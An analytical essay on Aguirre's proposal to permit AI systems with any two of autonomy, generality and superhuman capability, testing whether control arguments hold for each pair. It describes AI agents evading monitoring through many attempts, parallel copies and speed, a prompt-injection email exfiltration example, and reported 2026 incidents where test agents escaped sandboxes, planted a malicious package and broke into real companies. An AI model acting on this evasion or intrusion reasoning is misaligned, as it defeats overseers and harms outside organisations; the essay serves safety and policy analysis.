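# Allowing AI systems any two of autonomy, generality and superhuman capability: do the control arguments hold?

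## The rule that an AI system may have any two of three properties

Some proposals for regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) single out systems that combine autonomy, generality and superhuman capability. They would allow systems with only two of these properties, on conditions. Anthony Aguirre built a legal scheme on this idea in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), a rewrite of his *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. Under his scheme, a developer whose system has all three properties would face the strictest liability and need government approval before training it. A developer whose system lacks one of them would face lighter rules. The reasoning is that people stay in control of a system that lacks one of the properties.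 Each pair of properties needs its own argument for this claim.

A model is a computer program, now usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training is the automated process that sets those numbers by running the model on large amounts of data or many practice attempts and nudging the numbers towards better results. An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a payment, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model picks its next action based on the result.

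### The properties and the pairs

Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks, or to take consequential actions, without significant human involvement. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy because nobody steers it round the furniture. By contrast, Aguirre said in *Beyond Tool AI*, a 2025 TWiT podcast interview, that most AI systems of the time "sit there until you ask them to do something".

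A system is general if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers never specifically trained it for. A chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord, explains a recipe and fixes a spreadsheet formula is general in this sense. A system has superhuman capability if it performs better than top human experts, as a chess program on an ordinary phone does. Aguirre calls this property "intelligence", so the initials of the three properties are A-G-I.

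Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the three properties. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* gives as examples, in the chapter "Engineering the future", an auction bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go.

Taking away one property at a time gives the three permitted pairs:

- A **weak general agent** is autonomous and general but performs below the level of a human expert. Aguirre's example is a personal assistant, trustworthy and capable within limits.
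- A **narrow superhuman agent** is autonomous and superhuman within a fixed, limited range of tasks. The example is a self-driving car. It is a slightly awkward fit, because Aguirre picks the car for being narrow and autonomous and makes no claim that it drives better than the best human drivers.
- A **passive general superhuman system** can answer questions across most fields better than the experts in them, but takes no many-step action without direct human involvement. Aguirre also calls such question-answering systems "oracles".

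### Where the lines run

Aguirre sets out the boundaries of the three properties in two appendices. Appendix D sets the thresholds at which a system counts as "strong" in a property for regulation. Appendix C defines "passive", "narrow" and "weak" for liability. The examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games without being told the rules; Siri, Apple's voice assistant; and two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and the later and stronger o3.

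| Property | "Strong" (Appendix D) | Aguirre's examples | Lacking the property (Appendix C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or would do so after an easy change | Strong: self-driving cars, robots, trading bots. Not strong: GPT-4, image classifiers | "Passive": even after modest modification, has very little ability to act or do complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement and control |
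| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks outside its deliberate training, and can learn new ones | Strong: GPT-4, MuZero. Not strong: AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators | "Narrow": has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best; a general model must do so across a broad range | Strong: AlphaFold, MuZero, o3. Not strong: GPT-4, Siri | "Weak": roughly, falls below human expert level at its intended tasks |

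Appendix D's threshold for intelligence is lower than the word "superhuman" suggests, since matching an expert is enough. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the chapter of definitions in Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence) as superhuman. It can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and it can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. Aguirre points out that no single person can do this and that it would take a large collection of top experts. An autonomous, general system that only matched ordinary experts would therefore count as strong in all three properties under Appendix D without being full AGI.

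The scheme sets no matching ceiling on how strong the two permitted properties can be. An oracle about as good as a competent specialist and an oracle far beyond all human science are both strong in two properties, and only a general cap on computation automatically separates them. This matters in particular for the passive pair, generality and capability without autonomy, because an argument that the first oracle can be controlled may not hold for the second.

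The two appendices also define a weak system differently. The definition in Appendix C, which covers liability, depends on how well the system does the tasks its developer intends it for, while the one in Appendix D, which covers regulation, depends on the tasks it does best. Suppose a company sells a mediocre scheduling assistant that is also an expert at breaking into computers. Read literally, the definitions make it weak for liability and strong for regulation. Aguirre offers the Appendix C definition as a rough one and leaves the exact wording to later standards, so the mismatch is probably a drafting gap rather than a considered position, but the choice of definition determines which systems count as weak.

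A system counts as passive if it stays passive after a modest change, and as autonomous if someone could easily make it autonomous. Neither appendix has a similar clause for a narrow system that someone could broaden or a weak one that someone could strengthen. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the other two.

### Liability and the safe harbors

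The scheme starts with liability because regulation is slow. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entering into force. Legislators would declare that creating or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system is an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The developer would then be liable for any harm the system does, even if nobody can show that the developer was careless. This is strict liability, which US law already applies to explosives and to keeping wild animals.

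Liability would also be joint and several, so all the firms responsible for the system would be liable and would have to divide the liability among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could halt work that clearly endangers the public. Aguirre hopes that companies facing these rules will not build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy and controllable.

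A safe harbor is a legal condition that, when met, spares a developer the strictest liability. A system qualifies if it is weak, narrow or passive. A small model would also qualify if its computation stayed under a limit at least ten times below the general caps. Aguirre would set those caps at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model, where a FLOP is a single elementary arithmetic operation. The remaining safe harbor is for a system that is provably safe, secure and controllable, or for which a risk analysis shows negligible expected harm.

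To claim a safe harbor, the developer prepares a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system meets the condition. A government agency, or an auditor credentialed by that agency, has to approve it. For a small model, credible estimates of the computation are enough. A developer in a safe harbor still faces ordinary liability. Someone injured by the self-driving car can sue, but in the United States would normally have to show that the developer was at fault.

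Demonstrated controllability is a separate safe harbor, so the safe harbors for weak, narrow and passive systems must require less. A developer who relies on one of these three has to show that the system lacks superhuman capability, generality or autonomy, respectively. The law would then assume that people can control the system. If that assumption is wrong for one of the three pairs of properties, the safe harbor for that pair protects developers of systems that people cannot control.

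### The risk tiers

The licensing rules that Aguirre wants to follow are more demanding. They sort systems into five risk tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | To train | To deploy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm below an authorized level, plus independent safety audits, with approval from national authorities wherever people can use the model |
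| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority's prior approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a bound, plus specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill switch, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

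Systems with two of the three properties fall in RT-2, where audits include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, both from the outside and with access to its internals. Aguirre writes in Keep the Future Human that these systems have wider uses than one-property systems but carry "higher risk" and need "major efforts to manage". He contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger to show that a tool can hurt people badly without being inherently unsafe. For autonomous systems, he also wants a guarantee that limits their scope of action, meaning a stated probability of something happening and a reason to believe that figure.

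So an RT-2 developer must give evidence about the risk itself as well as about the missing property. This makes the tiers much less dependent on the control arguments than the safe harbors are. The tiers still depend on those arguments somewhat, because an RT-2 developer needs no prior approval to train and does not have to fit a kill switch. Those lighter terms make sense only if lacking a property lowers the danger.

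In this table, a system is banned only for exceeding a computation cap, not for being strong in all three properties. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre takes a firmer position, writing that the gate must stay closed to full AGI and superintelligence. The two positions are consistent if he expects that no developer of full AGI could meet the RT-3 conditions, and his pessimism about controlling such systems suggests that he does.

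Aguirre's tiers also depend on more than the number of properties a system has. He says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive, because of what a person could do with it. Other plans draw the line elsewhere. *A Narrow Path*, which Aguirre also endorses, would set outright prohibitions and send all frontier development through one international body, and some bills in the US Congress draw the line differently from both plans.

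### Where the scheme came from

The three properties predate the rule. The Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) proposed that researchers measure the performance, generality and autonomy of AI systems, so that they could compare models and policymakers could have clear criteria. It did not suggest that any two of the three would be acceptable.

The 2023 version of Aguirre's essay did not include the triad. In it he stressed that generality and capability are distinct, and proposed hard limits on computation. The September 2024 revision describes how a powerful AI system can stop being a tool and become an agent that replaces people, but its policy still consists of computation limits. The closest it comes to the later rule is a restriction on generality and capability, but not autonomy: in systems made of several parts, no opaque component should be both very general and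 superhumanly capable.

The triple intersection of autonomy, generality and superhuman capability was introduced as a basis for policy in March 2025. Aguirre's reason was that a cap on computation is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. By then the proposed training cap had risen from 10²⁶ FLOP in the 2024 revision to 10²⁷.

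Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, made a related case without the triad. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he urged governments to allow all "tool AI" that meets national safety standards, with little regulation for the equivalent of a hammer and much more for the equivalent of fentanyl. AGI would not be allowed until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees, just as a drug is not allowed until it is approved. The next month, at the Web Summit in Lisbon, Tegmark called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*. He also sketched a way to get trustworthy tools out of an untrusted AI. People write a specification, and the AI writes a program along with a proof that it meets the specification. People then need only check the proof, which is far easier than finding it.

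Tegmark defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals", which makes control part of the term's meaning. AGI doesn't qualify because nobody knows how to control it, but an agent does if people can control it; self-driving cars are among Tegmark's examples. No counterexample can refute the definition, but it doesn't help a regulator tell which systems are controllable. Aguirre's properties are meant to help with this, since an inspector can at least try to observe them, but his scheme relies on a claim that could turn out to be false. Tegmark may also deserve part of the credit for the triad, since the notes to The Trajectory's *Max Tegmark*, a 2025 interview, list "Max's A.G.I. Framework" and link it to the website of Aguirre's essay.

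### The three control arguments

Control here means that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down. The reason to expect control differs for each pair of properties.

- **Weak general agents:** such an agent may try its hand at anything, but it is less capable than human experts, so people can overpower it if it misbehaves.
- **Narrow superhuman agents:** such an agent outperforms everyone at its task, but people can predict what it will do, and it has no competence to act outside its one domain.
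- **Passive general superhuman systems:** such a system may know far more than its users, but it takes no many-step action without them, so its abilities stay under human direction.

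## What "under control" means and what each argument must show

All three arguments end in the word "control", which Aguirre defined more closely eight months after his essay. His paper *Control Inversion* (November 2025) argues that superintelligence would absorb power from people instead of granting it, and that people could not keep it under meaningful control. The five parts of control come from this paper. In a hospital that lets an AI agent order its supplies, they would mean the following:

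- Comprehensibility: staff can find out what the agent is doing and why, for instance why it bought 4,000 boxes of gloves on a Sunday.
- Goal modification: staff can tell the agent to put price before speed, and from then on it does.
- Behavioral boundaries: staff can restrict the agent to a budget and a list of suppliers, and the restriction holds.
- Decision override: staff can cancel the gloves.
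- Emergency shutdown: staff can stop the agent altogether.

Comprehensibility is hard to take literally. Aguirre compares inspecting the numbers in a neural network to looking for thoughts inside a brain. Requiring people to understand those numbers would rule out nearly every modern AI system, including AlphaGo, which he counts among the least problematic. The requirement has to be something weaker, such as knowing what kinds of things the system will do. Nobody can predict all of a chess program's moves, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but the program meets this weaker requirement because people know it will play chess.

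As stated, none of the three arguments covers all five parts of control. Overpowering a weak agent lets people override it or shut it down, but doesn't show them what it was doing beforehand. Keeping an agent in one domain sets a boundary, and predicting its behavior takes some understanding, but neither provides an off switch. People who have to carry out a passive system's suggestions can always decline, yet they may not understand the suggestions they accept. A defender could say that one part makes up for another, for example that a reliable off switch makes understanding less urgent. That is often true of ordinary machines, but it is an extra premise that needs its own argument.

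A system that can talk people out of pressing its off switch has in practice disabled it, so a definition of control must also cover the system's influence on people. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from corrigibility, which requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They formally define a variant, shutdown instructability, and show that an agent with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user.

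### Control, alignment and harmlessness

An aligned system wants what people want, but Aguirre points out that "people" is ambiguous. A system aligned with its user is obedient, while he calls a system sovereign if it pursues its own goals but acts in the interest of humanity as a whole. A sovereign system might treat everyone well and still refuse to shut down because it judges the order to be a mistake, in which case it would be aligned but not under control.

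Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* asks AI companies for safety measures that prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the AI is misaligned and deliberately tries to get round them. This standard is narrower than Aguirre's in one way, because it concerns outcomes, and a company could meet it without understanding the system or being able to change its goals. But it requires safety measures to work whatever the system wants, and the three control arguments are supposed to meet the same requirement. For example, if people can shut down a weak agent only because it is willing to let them, its weakness is not what keeps them in control.

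Good intentions don't guarantee control either. Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 435*, retells an analogy from *Control Inversion* that he finds "quite persuasive". In it, a chief executive lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400, or ten ordinary working weeks. The staff mean well, but they can't wait that long for every decision, so they bypass the chief executive and gradually take over running the company.

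The analogy fits the rule slightly awkwardly, because it works even if the staff are only faster than their boss, not cleverer, and speed is not one of the three properties. Aguirre limits speed separately, by capping how fast a model may compute.

Harmlessness is also separate from control, since a person can have perfect control of a system and use it to hurt people. Aguirre notes that someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A highly capable and highly loyal AI system would remove the need to persuade anybody, so its obedience would be part of the danger.

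An expert virology system that only answers questions about viruses is highly capable but neither autonomous nor general. Its single property would put it in tier RT-1, but Aguirre would probably make an exception and place it higher. He cites a former US executive order on AI that treated biological capabilities somewhat similarly. The exception applies only to the licensing tiers. Under the liability rules, the system could claim a safe harbor as either a narrow system or a passive one, and Aguirre writes that systems lacking two properties should find safe harbors even easier to claim.

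The exception doesn't refute any of the control arguments, since a terrorist who gets a virus recipe from the system is in control of the system. But a regulator who accepted all three arguments would still need separate rules against misuse.

### Three claims

"Any two are allowed" combines three claims. Let A mean that a system is highly autonomous, G that it is highly general, S that it is superhuman (or at expert level, which is Aguirre's threshold), and C that people control it. The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if ..., then ...".

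| Missing property | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman capability | ¬S → C | If a system is weak, people control it, however autonomous and general it is |
| Generality | ¬G → C | If a system is narrow, people control it, however autonomous and capable it is |
| Autonomy | ¬A → C | If a system is passive, people control it, however general and capable it is |

The symbols leave out the other two properties because the safe harbors require a developer to show only that one property is missing. The word "however" makes the claims very demanding, because the scheme sets no limit on the other two.

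Aguirre often claims less than this. In one heading he calls tool AI "(probably, in principle) manageable", and he adds below it that the tools should stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of early 2025. Elsewhere he says that tools avoid the dangers of full AGI as long as engineers make them controllable to a degree that matches their capability. These conditions make the claims much easier to believe, but the safe harbors for weak, narrow and passive systems don't include them and so rest on the stronger claims in the table.

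A definition can also make the claims trivially true. If "weak" simply meant "such that people can overpower it", nobody could refute the first row, and no inspector could use it. Tegmark's definition of tool AI has the same defect.

Taken together, the three rows are logically equivalent to a single statement:

¬C → (A and G and S)

The rule is that people lose control only of systems that have all three properties. A proof that the "worst outcome" requires all three would establish this only if that outcome is loss of control itself. If the proof showed only that human extinction requires all three, for example, people could still lose control of a narrow system, with results that were terrible but short of extinction.

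Showing that the triple is the most dangerous case proves much less, because it only ranks the systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that people had a 40% chance of losing control of a system with all three properties and a 15% chance with any two. The triple would be by far the worst, but all three claims in the table would still be false. Aguirre mostly argues for the ranking, writing that "the most acute risks" come from the triple intersection. The ranking is a good reason to put the strictest rules on the triple, but it doesn't show how lenient the rules for pairs can be.

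*Control Inversion* doesn't close this gap, because it is about superintelligence. It argues that systems that are extremely autonomous, general and capable escape control, or roughly (A and G and S) → ¬C. The rule depends on the converse, that only such systems escape control. The paper's claim could be true even if people also lost control of systems with only two of these properties. And finding a way to control full AGI would not weaken the case for allowing any two.

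A single counterexample refutes any row of the table if the row is read strictly. That is probably too harsh a test for a safety rule, since people occasionally lose control of cars and aircraft too. A fairer version is that, for every system lacking the property, the chance that people lose control is below some small number ε. This fits Aguirre's demand that RT-2 developers bound the risk of major harm below an authorized level. One accident would then be evidence about the size of the risk, and a run of accidents could show that the risk is above ε. How much one accident matters would depend on whether it came from a rare fault or from something common to all systems of that kind.

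### Two other triads

Four years before Aguirre's essay, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tied the danger to a different set of three properties. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at some set of tasks that brings significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

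The argument has six steps, with 2070 as the deadline. (1) Developers become able to build such systems at a feasible cost, and (2) they have strong incentives to do so. (3) Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive. (4) Some deployed systems then seek power, causing on the order of a trillion dollars of damage in total. (5) This grows until humanity permanently loses its power, and (6) that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

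These systems would work against the people trying to stop them, unlike hazards such as contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

Carlsmith's agentic planning resembles autonomy, and his advanced capability resembles superhuman capability, but his third property is strategic awareness rather than generality. A system that was superhuman at military strategy and could do little else might have all three of his properties, and Aguirre would class it as narrow. Such a system may not be possible, because understanding power over people probably takes a lot of general knowledge, and a Go program has no strategic awareness. In that case, though, the Go program is safe because it knows nothing about power, and an inspector who checks whether a system is narrow is checking a proxy for that ignorance.

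Carlsmith also doesn't say that people can lose control only of systems with all three of his properties. He describes his subject as "a very specific type of worry" and adds that there are lots of other ways to worry about AI. If his argument succeeds, it describes one route to catastrophe and leaves open whether systems that lack one of the properties could lead there by another.

A third triad, sometimes put as "pick two", consists of generality, agency and alignment. The conjecture is that an AI system can excel at any two of these only by compromising on the third. An oracle compromises on agency, a self-driving car on generality, and a general agent on alignment. This is a claim about what engineers can achieve, whereas Aguirre's rule is about what the law should allow. "Pick two" also leaves out capability, so it classes a general agent with modest abilities as compromising on alignment,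 while Aguirre's rule would permit that agent because it is weak.

If the conjecture is true, a general system must have limited agency to be aligned. But the conjecture doesn't imply that limited agency is enough, so it doesn't show that oracles are aligned.

### A rule of two in computer security

Computer security also has a two-out-of-three rule, a narrower one aimed at an attack called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Filters do not reliably stop this. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers got past most of 12 published defenses more than 90% of the time.

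Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) accepts that some injections will get through and limits what a hijacked agent can do. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

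In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to collect private emails from the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read the spam, get into the inbox and send a message. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, it never sees the instruction. If it has no access to private data, it has no private emails to forward. If a person has to approve each outgoing message, the attack fails at the last step, provided that the person reads the message before approving it. For this one attack, Meta has the kind of argument that Aguirre's rule needs, because the attack requires all three properties and removing any one of them stops it.

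Simon Willison, a programmer whose list of three dangerous properties helped inspire the rule, liked it a lot but objected to Meta's diagram, which labeled the pairs "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrustworthy inputs and can change things could do harm without ever touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the access property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter much, for example inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

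Ayzenberg's reply defends the pair by defining the missing property so broadly that an agent without it can hardly do anything important. One could defend passive AI systems in the same way, by counting every kind of influence on the world as autonomy, but then very few useful systems would be passive. The new label weakens the claim from "pairs are safe" to "pairs are safer than the triple", which falls short of Aguirre's rule.

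Meta also had the easier task, because it could write down the attack step by step and check that each step needs one of the properties. Aguirre's rule has to cover every way people might lose control of an AI system, and nobody has a complete list. Meta still warns that following its rule is not enough to protect against other threats, such as an agent's own mistakes.

### Two senses of "independent"

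An argument is independent, in one sense, if it needs no further safeguard. For weak agents, this would mean that people stay in control because the agent is weak, even without monitoring, alignment training or a sandbox. If control also depends on a sandbox, the argument shows only that people control agents that are both weak and sandboxed, and a safe harbor that requires only weakness is too lenient.

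The arguments can also be independent, meaning that they don't tend to fail together. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand if the failures are unrelated, but it could be as high as one in ten if they have a common cause, such as a test that misjudges all three properties. This matters for a system like the virology oracle, which is both narrow and passive and so has two arguments in its favor. The chance that both are wrong is only one in a hundred if the failures are unrelated, but the second argument may add nothing if they have a common cause.

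The rule as a whole gains less from this kind of independence, because it permits all three pairs and so needs every argument to hold. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if they always fail together. But unrelated failures can be dealt with one at a time. If people turned out to be unable to control passive systems, a regulator could withdraw that safe harbor and would have no new reason to doubt the other two.

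## Weak general agents: the argument that people can overpower them

A weak general agent may attempt things that its owners would never allow. Under this argument, that risk is acceptable because people would win the resulting contest. Aguirre gives the intuition in a footnote to his essay, where he calls the language models of early 2025 "something of a sweet spot" because they understand what people want but cannot deceive them in complicated ways or do great damage through a mistake.

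It takes four premises to get from this intuition to the claim that people control every weak agent:

1. The agent is below expert level in every skill that decides a contest with people.
2. People notice what it is doing in time to stop it.
3. People can reach every running copy of it.
4. Numbers and speed do not make up for its weakness.

A developer who claims the safe harbor for weak systems has to show something like the first premise, but the safe harbor does not address the other three.

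### Weak at what?

People's abilities tend to go together, so someone who can argue a case in court can usually also book a flight. AI systems' abilities go together much less reliably. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the extreme example of a chess program that outplays people but couldn't find its way to city hall.

General systems are also better at some tasks than others. In a table of AI types, Keep the Future Human suggests that OpenAI's o3, with tools, may have reached expert level "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". Two people could easily disagree about whether o3 is weak if one tested it on programming and the other on planning a holiday.

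This makes Aguirre's two definitions of "weak" a bigger problem for general agents than for other systems. The mediocre scheduling assistant that could break into computers counted as weak for liability but strong for regulation. A general agent with the same mix of skills would count as weak for both, because a general model is strong only if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks.

Such a lopsided system is plausible, and Aguirre himself describes something like it. He expects that a developer with a limited computation budget might spend half on general training and half on making the model very good at a few things. The result would be superhuman at those things and near-human at the rest. That sounds useful in a tool, but if the system were also autonomous, its safety would depend heavily on which things the developer picked.

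So the first premise has to be about the skills that matter in a contest with people, whatever the product is for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, lists abilities that could serve as a starting point: acting autonomously, deceiving people, inferring what they think, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and making and maintaining copies of itself. The list is not exhaustive, and experts disagree about what combination or level of these abilities would be enough for people to lose control. An inspector couldn't just average an agent's scores on the seven, since an agent that was very bad at six of them but excellent at persuasion might still be a formidable opponent.

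"Below expert level" is also an odd threshold, because an agent only has to be good enough to beat the defences it meets. Most of the people and computer systems it meets are neither experts nor protected by experts, so an agent well below expert level could still win many small contests.

### An agent that fails 999 times in 1,000

Suppose that an agent keeps trying to do something its owners have forbidden, and that each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. By any ordinary standard it is bad at this. But if it makes 10,000 attempts and nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

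1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Now suppose that people notice each failure with a probability of 5%, and that they stop the agent for good as soon as they notice one. An attempt can succeed (0.1%), or fail and get noticed (0.999 × 0.05, or about 5%), or fail without anyone noticing, in which case the agent is back where it started. Only a success or a noticed failure ends the contest, so the chance that the agent ever succeeds is

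0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

In this case, people miss 19 out of 20 failed attempts, but 98% of the time they still stop the agent before it succeeds. They stop it after about 20 attempts on average, while an agent this weak needs about 1,000 to succeed.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Situation | Chance that an agent succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| People notice 5% of failures and stop the agent at once | 2% |
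| The same, but the agent is ten times better at the task | 17% |
| Nobody notices, and the agent is ten times worse: 10,000 attempts | 63% |
| Nobody notices, and the agent is ten times worse: 100,000 attempts | 99.995% |
| People notice 5% of failures, but the agent gets in 1,000 more attempts before they stop it | 64% |
| 50 separate copies run, and people stop only the copy they catch | 63% |
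| People watch 5% of agents perfectly and the rest not at all (10,000 attempts) | 95% |

The argument depends more on detection than on weakness, because without detection weakness only delays the outcome, and an agent that is ten times weaker just needs ten times as long. When people are watching, weakness matters a good deal. Halving the agent's success rate then lowers the 2% to about 1%, as does doubling the rate at which people notice its failures.

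The table also shows that "in time" in the second premise should be measured in attempts. A human intruder who tries ten things a day needs 100 days to make 1,000 attempts, while a program that tries one a second needs 17 minutes. Speed can make up for weakness in this way, since a security team that responds within an hour is fast enough to stop the human but far too slow to stop the program.

Copies have a similar effect even if they never cooperate, and agents that work together as one system raise a further problem. If catching one copy leads people to stop all 50, the 63% figure falls back to about 2%. Aguirre would cap the computing speed of a system of connected networks, but the cap would presumably apply individually to copies that run separately.

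The first and last rows have the same average detection rate, 5%, but nearly opposite results. Good monitoring in one place doesn't help detect an agent that runs somewhere else, so a company's average detection rate is a poor measure of its safety.

The example is unfair to the argument in one respect, because the agent needs only one lucky success. Gaining any real power over people would surely take several difficult steps. Suppose a plan needs three steps in a row, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, and any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Each attempt at the whole plan then has a one in a billion chance, and even 10,000 unwatched attempts give the agent only about a 0.001% chance of succeeding. In this case, weakness does protect people. But if the agent can keep each completed step and retry only the next one, it will finish after about 3,000 attempts on average.

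Both kinds of task exist. Someone who tells a bank manager a bad lie doesn't get to try again with the same manager, whereas a password only has to be guessed once. There are also tasks at which the agent has no chance, however often it tries. A thousand beginners who each played a chess grandmaster would all lose, but they might well find the one unlocked car in a large car park. Numbers and speed make up for weakness when the task is a search, but much less when it takes one long piece of skilled work.

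### Two programs with no intelligence

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It is autonomous but has almost no intelligence, so it is a useful test of whether people can reach every copy of a weak system.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. He had tried to limit how often it copied itself, but he misjudged the limit, and the worm overloaded the machines it reached. By the usual estimate, it infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message with instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

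Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes, and most sites had recovered within days. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. People did overpower this worm, helped by the small size of the internet and by the worm's main fault, which made it impossible to overlook.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was much harder to deal with and infected millions of machines. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), an account that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

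Machines infected with Conficker tried 250 internet addresses every day to look for new instructions. Conficker's creators needed to own only one of these addresses, so the defenders had to get all of them first. Researchers began by buying the addresses, which would have cost thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future, according to CircleID (2009). Software companies, academics and the organizations that manage internet addresses then formed a working group to block the addresses. Conficker's creators responded with a version that used 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries.

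The slides *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), from ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's address system, describe a containment effort of nearly a year. According to the slides, the attackers had low cost and high reward, while the defenders had high cost and modest reward.

The effort mostly cut the authors off from their worm. They still updated nearly a million machines in early 2009 and used some of them to sell fake anti-virus software, which close to a million people bought. In 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind the sales.

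Removing the worm was harder. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied almost six years of records of infected machines trying to contact the blocked addresses. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period, long after the worm's creators had given up. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on Conficker. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP machines.

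Conficker is a counterexample to the third premise, at least if "can reach" means that people actually do it, but less clearly so if it means that they could if they really tried. As Asghari and colleagues point out, some internet providers may have decided that a worm nobody controlled wasn't worth the effort. The early contest was also partly between people, because human authors were improving the worm as the defenders worked. But the worm persisted in the later years, when nobody was improving it.

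Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists intelligent, self-replicating worms among the dangers of full AGI. The two older worms suggest that a program needs very little intelligence to spread and not much more to survive efforts to remove it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, another AI developer, then checked its own records. In September it published an assessment of four incidents, across seven test runs, in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems.

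The tests were hacking exercises in which an agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. A configuration mistake gave the agents internet access, although their instructions said they had none. In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model, unable to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it could not abort its task.

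These incidents went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three to April, and Anthropic found them on July 24, a day after it began looking. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some of the records. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three companies in the July account, and neither had noticed anything.

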